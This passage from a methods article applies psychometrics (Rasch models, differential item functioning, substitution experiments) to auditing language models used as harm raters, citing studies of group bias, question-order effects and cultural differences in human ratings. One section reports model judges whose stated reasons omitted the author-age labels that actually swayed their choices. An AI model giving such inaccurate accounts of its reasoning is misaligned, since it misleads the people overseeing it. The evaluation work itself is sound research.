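Similar averages are weak evidence that a model answers as people do. Human averages on this test are near the middle of the scale (2.89 to 3.66). Because some statements are reversed, a model that always chose the same option could also average near the middle. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes tests in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points. Their answers could look consistent by the usual measure of reliability even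 when the factor model fitted very badly. A harm form should therefore include some reversed questions, such as "Is this advice safe for the reader?"

Researchers can accept this evidence and still use some tests built for people, checking invariance case by case. Sühr and colleagues call for new tests designed for AI instead, though they would accept that a human test's scores measure the same trait if researchers first revalidated the test on models. Results so far are mixed. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared real respondents with respondents simulated by a language model. The simulated answers had similar medians, but the comparison failed at the configural step, with a CFI of 0.894 and an RMSEA of 0.099. A comparison of male and female respondents reached partial metric invariance but failed the scalar step.

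A model can reproduce a difference between groups without reproducing the structure of the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. Changing the job role in a profile moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 that separated real managers from other employees. But on a questionnaire about engagement at work, the loadings of 10 models resembled the human loadings no more than if the questions had been shuffled. Models also used less of the scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers was typically 0.79 for models, compared with 1.19 for people.

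Models may also differ in fewer ways than people do. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to well-being and found that the models varied mainly along one dimension.

An evaluator who compares harm ratings from models and people has to test invariance between the two groups. Comparing ratings for two user profiles requires invariance between the profiles, but that isn't enough to show that the form measures harm. The five questions could mostly capture how alarming the wording is, and do so equally well at both ages.

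### Separating the rater from the text

The many-facet Rasch model, introduced earlier for rating forms, separates a text's harmfulness from a rater's readiness to flag, which factor analysis of the form doesn't do. It sets the log odds that a rater chooses a category over the one just below it to θ − δ − α − τ, where θ is the text's harmfulness, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the rater's severity and τ is the threshold for that category. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0.5 and τ is 0. A rater with a severity of −0.5 has log odds of 1, or a 73% chance of choosing the higher of the two categories. A rater with a severity of 0.5 has log odds of 0, or a 50% chance. The model assumes that these two raters differ by 1 in log odds on every text and every question.

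That assumption is a form of invariance, and the evaluator can test it by adding a term for one rater and one group:

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ − β

If a model's β is −0.4 for texts about Muslims, its odds of choosing the higher category are about 1.5 times what its general severity predicts. Researchers often report exp(β), here 0.67, where a value below 1 means the model has a lower threshold for flagging texts about that group. Psychometricians call such a shift in severity differential rater functioning.

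### Nine models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol used this approach to compare nine language models with people. They used the human scale from *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built from people's answers to the ten-question hate-speech form described earlier. For most of their tests, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at their values on the human scale, then estimated how the models differed.

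All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, with a severity of −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27, so Llama's odds of choosing a higher category were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

A single severity value was not enough to describe a model, however. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's general severity predicted. The models applied the label "hate speech" broadly, as mentioned earlier, but they generally set a higher bar for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people and only one of the nine models (11%) said it called for genocide.

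The researchers also built a scale from the models' ratings alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but placed the most extreme questions further apart. Two scales can therefore rank comments similarly but differ in how strong a comment must be to count as dehumanising or violent.

#### Disordered steps

On a five-point question, each threshold τ should be higher than the one before. When two thresholds are in the wrong order, some category is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The models' thresholds were in order for four questions, including sentiment and respect. Insult and status each had one step out of order, while dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no clear order.

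The models still agreed closely with each other on the violence question (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), so high agreement does not guarantee that the five categories form a usable scale. The genocide categories had not worked for human raters either, and the human scale reduced all three extreme questions to two categories.

#### Question order

Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last. Most models became more severe. The change was significant for the four models that scored lowest on the researchers' index of capability: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, MiniMax M2.5 and Grok 4.1. The odds of moving up a category fell by about 24% for MiniMax and about 46% for GPT-OSS.

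Asking the questions one at a time made little difference to most models, but MiniMax's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03. If an evaluator used one question order for 35-year-old users and another for 75-year-old users, a shift like this could look like an effect of age. Each profile should get the same question orders, preferably several.

#### Target groups

The largest test used 5,990 comments. Each had at least four human raters, and at least 75% of them agreed on which group the comment targeted. The nine models and 14 target groups gave 126 rater-by-group terms, of which 82 were significant. Chance would produce about 13 even at the 10% level, the loosest threshold the researchers marked.

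All nine models had lower thresholds for comments aimed at Muslims, and most also had lower thresholds for comments aimed at Jews. Thresholds for comments about gay people were generally higher. For comments about Black people, thresholds were lower in the less capable models and generally higher in the more capable ones. Llama and Grok had the most significant terms.

The number of significant terms probably overstates how certain the individual results are. Each model rated each comment once, answering all ten questions together. A single misreading could therefore change several answers, which the statistical model treats as separate evidence. The researchers argue that repeated samples would change the standard errors little because they had so many comments, but repetition wouldn't remove this dependence between questions. The agreement among all nine models about Muslims is harder to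 attribute to chance, even though the models aren't fully independent.

### What a rater-by-group term can show

A significant term shows that a model and the human scale treat comments about one group differently. It doesn't show which of them is uneven. Let b be the model's own extra severity for a group, and h the extra severity of the people who built the scale. If h is positive, people flag comments about that group too little, and each comment's human score is lower than its true hatefulness by h. The term that the evaluator estimates is then

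β = b − h

A β of −0.4 could mean that people are even-handed and the model is 0.4 too ready to flag comments about Muslims, or that the model is even-handed and people are 0.4 too reluctant to flag them. More ratings from the same people and models won't show which is true. β is also relative to the model's overall severity, so a model that flagged comments about every group too readily could have no unusual β values.

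People rate comments differently depending on who the target is. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) used the same collection of comments to compare how severely raters judged comments about Black people and comments about white people. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful category were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people, after adjusting for the comment's estimated hatefulness. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Raters varied widely within both groups, and for most individual raters the difference was not significant.

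In a separate analysis of eight racial groups, raters in most groups were more ready to flag comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. (The 2022 equation adds the group term instead of subtracting it, so a positive value means *more* readiness to flag.) Sachdeva and colleagues call this "annotator sensitivity" and avoid the word "bias" because there is no known true rating for these comments.

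The makeup of the panel therefore affects the human scale. Suppose members of a target group are 0.35 more ready to flag comments about their group, the median difference for Black raters. Raising their share of the panel from 10% to 50% (invented figures) would move a comment's score by about 0.14 and the odds by about 15%. This change is modest, but an error shared by nearly all the raters could be larger, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) describe how social stereotypes can influence people's hate-speech labels, which makes a shared error plausible.

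Differences in the comments' content are another possible explanation. Comments about Muslims may mention terrorism more often, while comments about gay people may contain more slurs. If models and people disagree about terrorism or slurs in general, that disagreement will look like a reaction to the group. Wang and Song avoided this problem by changing only the group in otherwise identical sentences. A rater-by-group term that persists on such sentences is better evidence that the group itself matters.

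An evaluator can also build several human scales, each from a different group of raters. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Kivlichan, 2022) describes a study in which three pools of American raters (African American, LGBTQ, and neither) labelled the same comments. If a model's threshold for comments about Muslims is low on both a scale built by Muslim raters and one built by other raters, the result doesn't depend on which of those panels the evaluator chose. If it is low on only one, the report should give both results. This comparison doesn't settle whether either panel should serve as the standard.

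The same method works when the group is the recipient, if the evaluator again treats the advice to each reader as a separate text. Suppose doctors rate the advice 1.2 log odds more harmful on average for a 75-year-old than for a 35-year-old. If the model's log odds rise by 1.5, then 1.2 of that rise matches the doctors' view of the danger, and the remaining 0.3 is a rater-by-group difference. If the doctors overstate the effect of age by 0.3, the true increase is 0.9 and the model overstates it by 0.6.

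## Finding out why an item was flagged

A differential item functioning (DIF) statistic measures a gap but doesn't identify its cause. Suppose that, after matching, a model appears to rate the tip about cleaning gutters from a ladder 1.0 point more harmful for a user of 75 than for a user of 35, on a scale from 1 to 7. The same flag could appear because the model assumes that the older user has poor balance, because it reacts to any mention of old age, or because the evaluator's software misread some of the answers.

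It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. The evaluator looks for errors, compares the flag with the expectation table, and asks reviewers to read the item without telling them the direction of the gap. An experiment comes last because it needs new ratings.

### Errors and expectations

The evaluator should read some of the raw answers, confirm that the group labels aren't swapped, and check whether the item is still flagged with another reasonable matching score and set of anchors. Then they should collect fresh ratings with new wordings, because a flagged item's gap is often exaggerated. If an item's true shift is 0.4 in log odds and the standard error is 0.2, only about half of all studies will flag it at the 5% level. Those studies will estimate the shift at about 0.55 on average, because they are the ones in which chance raised the estimate.

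If the gap remains, the evaluator compares it with the expectation table. A rise within the table's range is benign DIF, and the evaluator can stop. Suppose the table gives an expected rise of up to half a point for the ladder tip because older people fall more easily. The observed rise is twice that, so it needs an explanation.

### Reviewers who don't know the direction

People who know that an item was rated as more harmful for older users will usually find a reason for it. It is better to mix ten flagged items with ten unflagged ones and ask reviewers whether each would be more dangerous to one group, and if so, which one and why. If they guessed between the two groups at random, they would name the group with the higher harm rating on at least nine of the ten flagged items only about 1% of the time. The unflagged items show how often reviewers give reasons when there is nothing to explain.

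A correct prediction can suggest a fact that the group label might stand in for, such as poor balance, which the evaluator can then test. It doesn't justify the gap, because the reviewers and the model may share a stereotype.

### The substitution experiment

In a substitution experiment, the evaluator varies the group label and the suspected fact separately. Here the label is the user's age, and the prompt either doesn't mention balance, states that the user has poor balance, or states that a recent test found it normal. The table gives invented mean ratings of the ladder tip, with two possible results for the older user:

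| Balance | Aged 35 | Aged 75, if age stands in for balance | Aged 75, if age has its own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| not mentioned | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| poor | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| tested and normal | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

When the prompt doesn't mention balance, the older age adds 1.0 in both cases. In the middle column, it adds only 0.1 when the prompt mentions that the user has poor balance. The model seems to use age as a stand-in for balance only when the prompt leaves balance out. In the last column, age adds 1.0 whether or not the prompt mentions poor balance, so an assumption about balance can't explain the effect.

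The first two rows would also fit a model that rarely rates any ladder advice above 4, since age would then add little to a rating that was already 4.0 for some other reason. The row that denies the fact helps rule this out. If the model uses age as a proxy for balance, the denial should remove nearly all of age's effect, as in the middle column. If the model has merely reached its usual maximum, the rating for a 75-year-old with normal balance should stay near 3.

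The evaluator should include the denial for both ages, because any mention of balance might lead the model to factor falls into its rating. The evaluator should also test a few anchor items under the same conditions. If their ratings also rise by 1.0 at age 75, the effect isn't specific to ladders.

Small effects take many runs to measure. With 50 independent wordings in each condition and a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 0.2. The 95% interval for the remaining age effect of 0.1 would then run from about −0.3 to 0.5. The evaluator could conclude that age adds less when the prompt mentions the poor balance, but not that it adds nothing.

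Two recent studies of language models use parts of this design. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes people by group cues, such as religion or national origin, and by relevant facts, such as employment and language skills. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), adding a user's occupation to a demographic label generally reduced the differences between groups in the models' answers, as one would expect if the models had partly used the demographic label as a proxy for expertise.

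*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of urgency. Eleven models assigned one of five priority levels to transcripts of emergency calls, and the researchers changed only the religious appearance, sex or race of a person in the call. In six scenarios with violence in progress, the change moved the average priority by 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. In nine less clear scenarios, such as an abandoned bag or someone loitering, it moved the average priority by 0.207 levels.

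These were different scenarios, so the study doesn't show what would happen if someone added the missing facts to the same call. The label also didn't always raise the priority. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised it by 0.385 when he left a bag in a subway station but lowered it by 0.233 when he stood near a monument with a backpack.

### What a remaining label effect means

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* defines social bias as the penalty for a group cue that remains after accounting for the relevant individual facts. In harm ratings, a remaining penalty is evidence of bias but not proof, because the stated facts may leave out a legitimate reason for it. For example, a 75-year-old with perfect balance may still be more likely than a younger user to break a hip in a fall. The evaluator can add that both users have normal bone density and see whether the effect of age shrinks.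 The penalty may also remain because the model treats a stated fact as unreliable, or because the prompt states the fact too vaguely to replace what the group label implies.

The case for bias grows stronger each time another plausible explanation fails to account for the label effect. It is strongest for items such as the mosque's opening hours, where it is hard to name any risk that the label could indicate.

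### Using the average risk of a group

If the label is a proxy for a risk, the evaluator still has to decide whether the model should use the label to judge risk. Ignoring the label would still mean relying on an average. Kempermann and colleagues point out that a judge without a profile in effect assumes an average user, which hides large differences in risk.

Relying on the group's average is easiest to defend when the difference in risk is well documented, the model lacks the relevant fact about the individual user, and the extra caution places little burden on the user. The extra caution should also disappear when the user supplies that fact. Extra caution about a ladder could meet these conditions. A higher rating that makes a chatbot refuse the question would be harder to defend, especially if the chatbot could have asked about the user's balance instead.

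The size of the effect matters too. If the model averages over users with poor and normal balance, the experiment gives a rough estimate of the share of users it assumes have poor balance:

share = (rating when not mentioned − rating when normal) / (rating when poor − rating when normal)

In the middle column this is (3.0 − 2.0) / (4.1 − 2.0), or 48%. The same calculation gives 5% at age 35. If the true share at 75 were 30%, an invented figure, the rating with no mention of balance should be about 2.6. About 0.6 of the 1.0-point gap would reflect a real difference in risk and the other 0.4 exaggeration. The formula treats the steps on the scale as equal, so its result is only a guide.

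### Judges that ignore relevant context

A model can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose it rates the ladder tip 2.0 at both ages when the prompt doesn't mention balance, and 2.1 at both ages when the user has poor balance. A DIF test comparing the two ages wouldn't flag the tip, even though poor balance makes the advice much more dangerous and the model's rating barely rises.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how far 13 models change their safety verdicts when they should. Three of the models were built for safety classification. The judges labelled requests as safe or unsafe, with and without a short explanation of unfamiliar terms. The researchers measured each judge's sensitivity to context as

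sensitivity = number of verdicts that change when context is added / number of requests

One dataset had 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, around when training data ended for many of the judges. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. In a second dataset, with 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the explanations gave no consistent benefit. The judges' verdicts stayed the same on more than 70% of those requests, probably because their training data already covered most of the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm in either dataset.

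A judge that is right without the explanation has no reason to change its verdict, so low sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault. High sensitivity can be a bad sign. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 requests and then changes 30 verdicts after seeing the explanation, at least 20 of those changes must be from right to wrong. This is why the researchers also reported accuracy and F1.

Their experiments with the safety policy provide the stronger evidence of rigidity. One altered policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. In the multilingual dataset, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although following the new policies would have required changing more than 15%. The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests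 that they had mostly been applying standards learned in training.

The judges could follow unusual rules in other settings. Most scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and other harmless topics when the policy declared only ball sports unsafe. The judges also changed more than twice as many verdicts under the altered policies when the prompt avoided the word "safety" and asked them to sort requests into categories 1 and 2.

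But more changes did not always mean better judgments. Under the self-harm and sexual-content policy, the neutral categories raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe cases and accuracy on unsafe cases) from 57.5% to 68.1% on the multilingual requests. Under the stricter policy, they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges assessed the requests together with a model's replies.

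None of these experiments used user profiles, but a study by In and colleagues did. In that study, three versions of Llama Guard, a family of models trained to classify harmful content, refused only 4.4% to 5.8% of the instructions that were harmful for the user described, such as a request to buy beer when the user has alcohol use disorder. These are older models, and newer judges can respond to profiles, as OpenAI's o3 did in the study by Kempermann and colleagues.

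An evaluator can adapt the sensitivity measure to harm ratings by calculating it separately for relevant and irrelevant facts. In an invented example, the expectation table lists 20 items whose ratings should rise when the prompt adds a relevant fact, and another 20 whose ratings should stay the same when it adds an irrelevant one. If the rating rises on 6 of the first 20 and changes on 1 of the other 20, irrelevant facts rarely affect the model's ratings, but most relevant facts don't raise them as expected.

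### Item features and mediators

The substitution experiment examines one item at a time. If an evaluator has many flagged items, explanatory item response models can test whether the flags share a feature. In a simple version, the shift on each item depends on features that the evaluator has coded by hand:

shift = β₀ + β₁ × (physical danger) + β₂ × (mentions religion) + remainder

Each feature is 1 if the item has it and 0 if it doesn't. A β₁ of 0.7 would mean that the shift for older users is 0.7 larger on items about physical danger than on otherwise similar items. But if those items are also longer, β₁ may partly reflect length unless the model includes it. When discriminations are equal, the choice of anchors affects only β₀.

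A mediator is a variable through which group membership may affect the rating. For example, the evaluator might use a separate prompt to ask the model how likely the user is to fall, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the answer is 2 points higher at age 75, and each point raises the log odds of a flag by 0.3, then age raises the log odds by 0.6 through the estimated risk of falling. If age also adds 0.2 directly, the total increase is 0.8. Wallin and Huang list mediated models like this among the ways to investigate DIF.

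This calculation assumes that nothing else affects both the mediator and the rating. An alarming phrase in the prompt could raise both and be mistaken for a concern about falls. Wallin and Huang give a similar warning about response times in exams, where a quick answer may come from fluency, guessing or a lack of effort. Even if a gap shrinks after accounting for such a measure, the measured behaviour may not have caused it. An experiment that changes the fact directly gives better evidence.

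### Finding words linked to DIF

Language models can also help find the wording behind a flag. Maeda and Lu studied school test items, using a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a model's prediction of DIF. "Summarize" and "narrator" were linked to DIF in favour of girls, while the names John, Karen and Aaron tended to be linked to DIF in favour of White students. The phrase "dog walks" was linked to DIF in favour of students without disabilities, perhaps because some students with disabilities can't walk a dog. Other words on the lists, such as "a" and "for", were probably noise.

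When the researchers trained the same kind of model twice from different random starting points, the words' contributions correlated at only 0.60 between the two runs. They estimated that averaging the runs gave a reliability of 0.75.

The links are also only correlations. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, they will do better on writing questions, and "summarize" will be linked to DIF because it appears in those questions. Replacing the word wouldn't remove the difference. Maeda and Lu suggest that many reviews of flagged items are inconclusive because the reviewers look for a fault in the wording when the item measures a skill the test is supposed to include.

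They did replace the most influential word in each item with an unknown-word marker, and the predictions mostly changed as expected. But this was a test of the prediction model, since no students answered the altered questions. An evaluator of harm ratings can go further by changing the word and asking the rating model for a new rating. Only 20 or 40 items are far too few to train a predictor, but a language model could still suggest words to try.

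### The model's stated reasons

Asking the model why it gave a rating is easy, and the answer may suggest a fact to test, but it can't establish what caused the rating. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for plausible explanations citing features that didn't cause the decision.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They added a false label to each text, such as "old author" or "young author", then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two stories 29 percentage points more often when it was labelled "old" and the second "young" than when the labels were reversed. None of the six models mentioned the author's age in its reasons for choosing a story. When choosing between factual answers, two models mentioned age in about 8% of their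 reasons and the other four never did.

A model can also mention a label that has little overall effect. Qwen3 referred to the author's race in 46% of the reasons it gave when judging factual answers, yet swapping the labels produced a net change of only 3 percentage points in its choices. Larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. These models are now old, and they judged quality rather than harm, but an evaluator still shouldn't clear a model of age bias just because its reasons never mention age.

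### What to do with a confirmed item

Once the evaluator is reasonably sure of the cause, there are five main choices:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| rewrite the item | the text leaves out something important, such as the height of the ladder | real replies may be just as vague, and the new item needs new ratings |
| drop it | nobody can repair it, and other items cover the same harm | the set covers less, or may miss that kind of harm altogether |
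| keep it | the construct justifies the gap | total scores will include the gap, so reports have to explain it |
| score it separately by group | the unjustified shift is about the same for everyone in the group | the developer must know each user's group, which may be private |
| change the model | the model reacts to the label without a good reason | the change may create new errors, so every item needs testing again |

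Dropping a biased question from an exam protects the pupils because the question no longer affects their marks. But if a model still rates similar replies for real users, dropping an item from its harm-rating test does not protect those users, and may even make the problem harder to notice.

Whether separate scoring works depends on the result of the substitution experiment. Suppose the developer subtracts 1.0 from the ladder tip's rating for every 75-year-old user. If age has its own effect, the correction works for the user with poor balance, whose rating falls from 5.0 to 4.0, the same as at 35. If age is a proxy for balance, that user's rating falls from 4.1 to 3.1, and the advice looks safer for an older person with poor balance than for a younger one.

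Changing the model deals with the cause most directly, but adding an instruction to the prompt may not be enough. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often kept applying the same standards when the policy changed. Retraining could teach the model to ignore age even when it matters. The new test should therefore include the item that led to the change, along with the sleeping pill and other items whose ratings ought to differ.

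Wallin and Huang note that how evaluators treat flagged items can change individual scores and the estimated difference between groups, so evaluators should compare the effects of each option before choosing one. For harm ratings, they could calculate the totals with the item kept, dropped and scored separately. If the group difference changes much, the report should give all three results.

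## What can be settled without an outside standard of harm

The tests so far compare a model's ratings with other ratings by the same model. If the model is biased on most of the items, these tests can miss the bias or flag the wrong item. To detect that kind of bias, an evaluator needs a criterion, meaning a standard of harm that doesn't depend on the model's ratings.

### When most of the items are biased

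Suppose a model is more suspicious of Muslim users than of users with no religion. In two invented cases, describing the user as Muslim raises the log odds of a flag by 0.5 for no good reason. This happens on all five replies in a set in the first case, and on only four of the five in the second. All the replies have the same item discrimination, and the evaluator sets the scale with the median rule from the section on anchor items.

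| Reply | Case 1: true bias | Case 1: apparent shift | Case 2: true bias | Case 2: apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to hire a van | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Where to buy fertiliser | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| How to fly a drone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| How to photograph a station | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave a bicycle unlocked | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| General difference between groups | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

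In the first case, the test flags nothing. The bias appears as a difference in the latent trait, as if the model were more cautious in runs for Muslim users. In the second case, the test flags only the bicycle reply, the one item that the model rates fairly. The model seems too lenient on that reply for Muslim users, and an evaluator who "corrected" this would extend the bias to every item.

Other rules do no better. Comparing each item with the average of the other four gives −0.5 for the bicycle and about +0.13 for each of the rest. Wallin and Huang describe another option, requiring the shifts to add up to zero, which gives −0.4 for the bicycle and +0.1 for each of the rest. They point out that one can't justify either this rule or the median rule from the ratings. Collecting more ratings would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

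Test developers have long known about this circularity. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), a history of fairness research in testing, explains that the best available measure of the ability a question tests is often the test that contains the question. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, explains that researchers had no external criterion, so they turned to relative difficulty and looked for questions on which the gap between groups was larger than on the others. This method can't detect a bias that all the questions share.

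An evaluator can run the same language model under both user profiles, whereas an exam board can't change a pupil's ethnicity and test the same pupil again. In the second case, the evaluator could tell from the raw ratings that the word "Muslim" changed the ratings of four items by 0.5 and didn't change the bicycle's rating, but not how much each rating should have changed.

Human labels can reveal an error that a model makes under every profile. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech while playing 21 different personas. Compared with the human labels, all three models overstated how bad the posts were under every persona. GPT-OSS 120B labelled more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech under almost every persona. Its personas agreed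 closely, so comparing them would have missed most of this error.

### Recorded injuries and losses

Records of actual harm may be more complete for one group than for another, so they are not the ideal criterion they seem to be. For the sleeping pill, an evaluator could count how many users of each age fell after taking it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users fall at either age, but hospitals record 60% of the older users' falls and 30% of the younger users'. The records would show 12 falls per 1,000 older users and 6 per 1,000 younger users, so the pill would look twice as dangerous at 75. These figures are invented, but older people's falls may well get more medical attention.

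The model's decisions can also remove the evidence. If a filter blocks the advice for everyone over 70, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had received it. And many harms, such as insults, leave no record.

Even when records exist, they may be only weakly related to the scores. Camilli reports that in 72 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US employment test, scores correlated with measures of job performance at only 0.12 on average for black employees and 0.19 for nonminority employees. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores explained roughly 1% and 4% of the variation in performance. An evaluator can learn little about whether scores are fair from a criterion so weakly related to them.

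### Equal measurement and equal prediction

A complete and accurate record of harm would still leave a choice between two kinds of fairness. Equal measurement means that equally harmful advice gets the same average rating in both groups. Equal prediction means that advice with the same rating does the same average harm in both groups. The two usually conflict when the advice is more harmful on average in one group and the ratings contain random error.

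In an invented example, the true harmfulness of a set of advice averages 2 for readers aged 35 and 3 for readers aged 75. The model's ratings are right on average for both ages, so measurement is equal. Within each age group, half of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in harmfulness and the other half is error. In other words, the reliability is 0.5. If harmfulness and error are normally distributed, the best estimate of a text's harmfulness is

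reliability × rating + (1 − reliability) × group average

For a text rated 3, this gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 for the younger reader and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 for the older reader. Advice with the same rating therefore does more harm at age 75. A rating of 3 is above the younger readers' average, so it is more likely to be an overestimate for them.

In general, if reliability and spread are the same in both groups, the gap in harm at the same rating is

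(1 − reliability) × difference in average harmfulness

The gap disappears only if the ratings contain no error or the groups have the same average. The developer could remove it here by adding one point to every rating for older readers. But then equally harmful advice would get a higher rating for a 75-year-old reader than for a 35-year-old, and measurement would no longer be equal.

The same pattern appears in education. Camilli cites a review of 49 studies in which US college admission tests overpredicted the first-year grades of African American and Hispanic students by about 0.11 on a four-point scale. Random error in the tests can cause overprediction for any group with a lower average score, so this result doesn't prove that the tests measure these students differently.

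An evaluator who has injury records should therefore estimate the reliability of the ratings first. A gap in harm between groups at the same rating isn't evidence of unequal measurement if it is about as large as the formula predicts. Equal prediction may still matter more to a developer whose filter blocks everything above a fixed rating, because it determines how much harm gets through for each group.

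### Experts and rules

Expert judgment suits physical and financial dangers. Doctors know how sedatives affect older people, so they can rate advice about taking them without seeing the model's ratings. Experts are less reliable at explaining why an item behaves differently across groups. Camilli reports that when judges tried to predict which test questions would show differential item functioning (DIF), their predictions correlated little with the statistics. In 1951, Eells and colleagues examined more than 650 items from eight intelligence tests and found many large gaps between richer and poorer children that they couldn't explain. The lack of an explanation doesn't show whether such a gap is fair.

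A law or a company policy gives a more definite answer. Under US hiring guidelines, for example, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose an evaluator applies this threshold to a chatbot that answers 90% of harmless questions from users with no religion and 70% of the same questions from Muslim users. The ratio is 78%, just below the threshold. In employment law, such a gap doesn't prove discrimination. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the employer has refused an alternative that affects the group less. An evaluator who finds a gap could likewise ask the developer to justify it.

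But the law can change without any change in how harmful something is. In 2001, the US Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue over unintended disparate effects under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Camilli notes that the decision had no bearing on professional standards of test fairness. Rules also differ between countries and companies, so a model can follow one of them and still misjudge harm.

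### How much people's ratings differ by group

None of these standards is a natural choice for offence, or for advice that would lead someone to break a religious rule. For those, the obvious criterion is how members of the group rate the text. The usefulness of that criterion depends partly on how much groups differ.

User groups seem to differ little in their average harm ratings. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers also included combinations of traits. Race or ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion didn't significantly predict a person's general level of ratings.

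Even 2.3% may be too high, because with only 100 people, 13 traits that had no effect would be expected to explain about 13% of the differences between people's average ratings by chance. The analysis of traits also accounted for differences between prompts but not for each person giving 150 related ratings, so it probably overstated how certain the effects were.

Small average differences can hide large ones on particular items. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for such items in existing safety datasets. Out of 1,062 candidate records, only eight datasets gave both the raters' demographics and their countries. They grouped the countries into cultural zones, using a map based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict their ratings even after accounting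 for the available demographics, such as age, gender and ethnicity. The effect was modest, as adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.6%.

They then sorted raters into four broader groups, according to whether their countries leaned towards traditional or secular values, and towards survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority of exactly one group would probably call it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, which all five raters from traditional, self-expression countries called harmful and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did.

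Some of the 10% may be due to chance. To score an item, Saakyan and colleagues multiply the probability that most of one group would call it unsafe by the probabilities that most of each other group would not. The comment about the Church scores 98%. But they accepted groups with as few as three raters. If two of three raters in one group and none of three in another vote "unsafe", the score is 69% × 94%, or 64%, which is above their 50% threshold.

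If two groups of three raters held the same views and each rater had a 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, about 17% of items would still count as culturally sensitive by chance. The datasets with rates of about 10% to 14% mostly had 26 to 52 raters per item, split into two to four groups, so chance should matter less there. With a stricter threshold of 70%, the overall rate fell to about 3%.

It can also be hard to tell which difference between groups matters. In DICES-990 (2023), one of the eight datasets, 119 people from the United States and India rated 990 chatbot conversations. Saakyan and colleagues found 130 conversations that only one of two cultural groups would probably call unsafe. For 107 of these, that group was the one with more traditional and survival-oriented values. But all the raters in that group had the same ethnicity, so these counts can't separate culture from ethnicity.

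### Can a model stand in for the group?

Recruiting raters from every group is expensive, so developers may prefer to ask a model to answer as a member of the group. The study by Occhipinti and colleagues, described in the first section, found that, on average, this moved models trained to follow instructions towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. Their comparison of average ratings shows why. The table covers these models, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

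| Task and group | Real raters' difference from the overall average | Change when the model answers as the group |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

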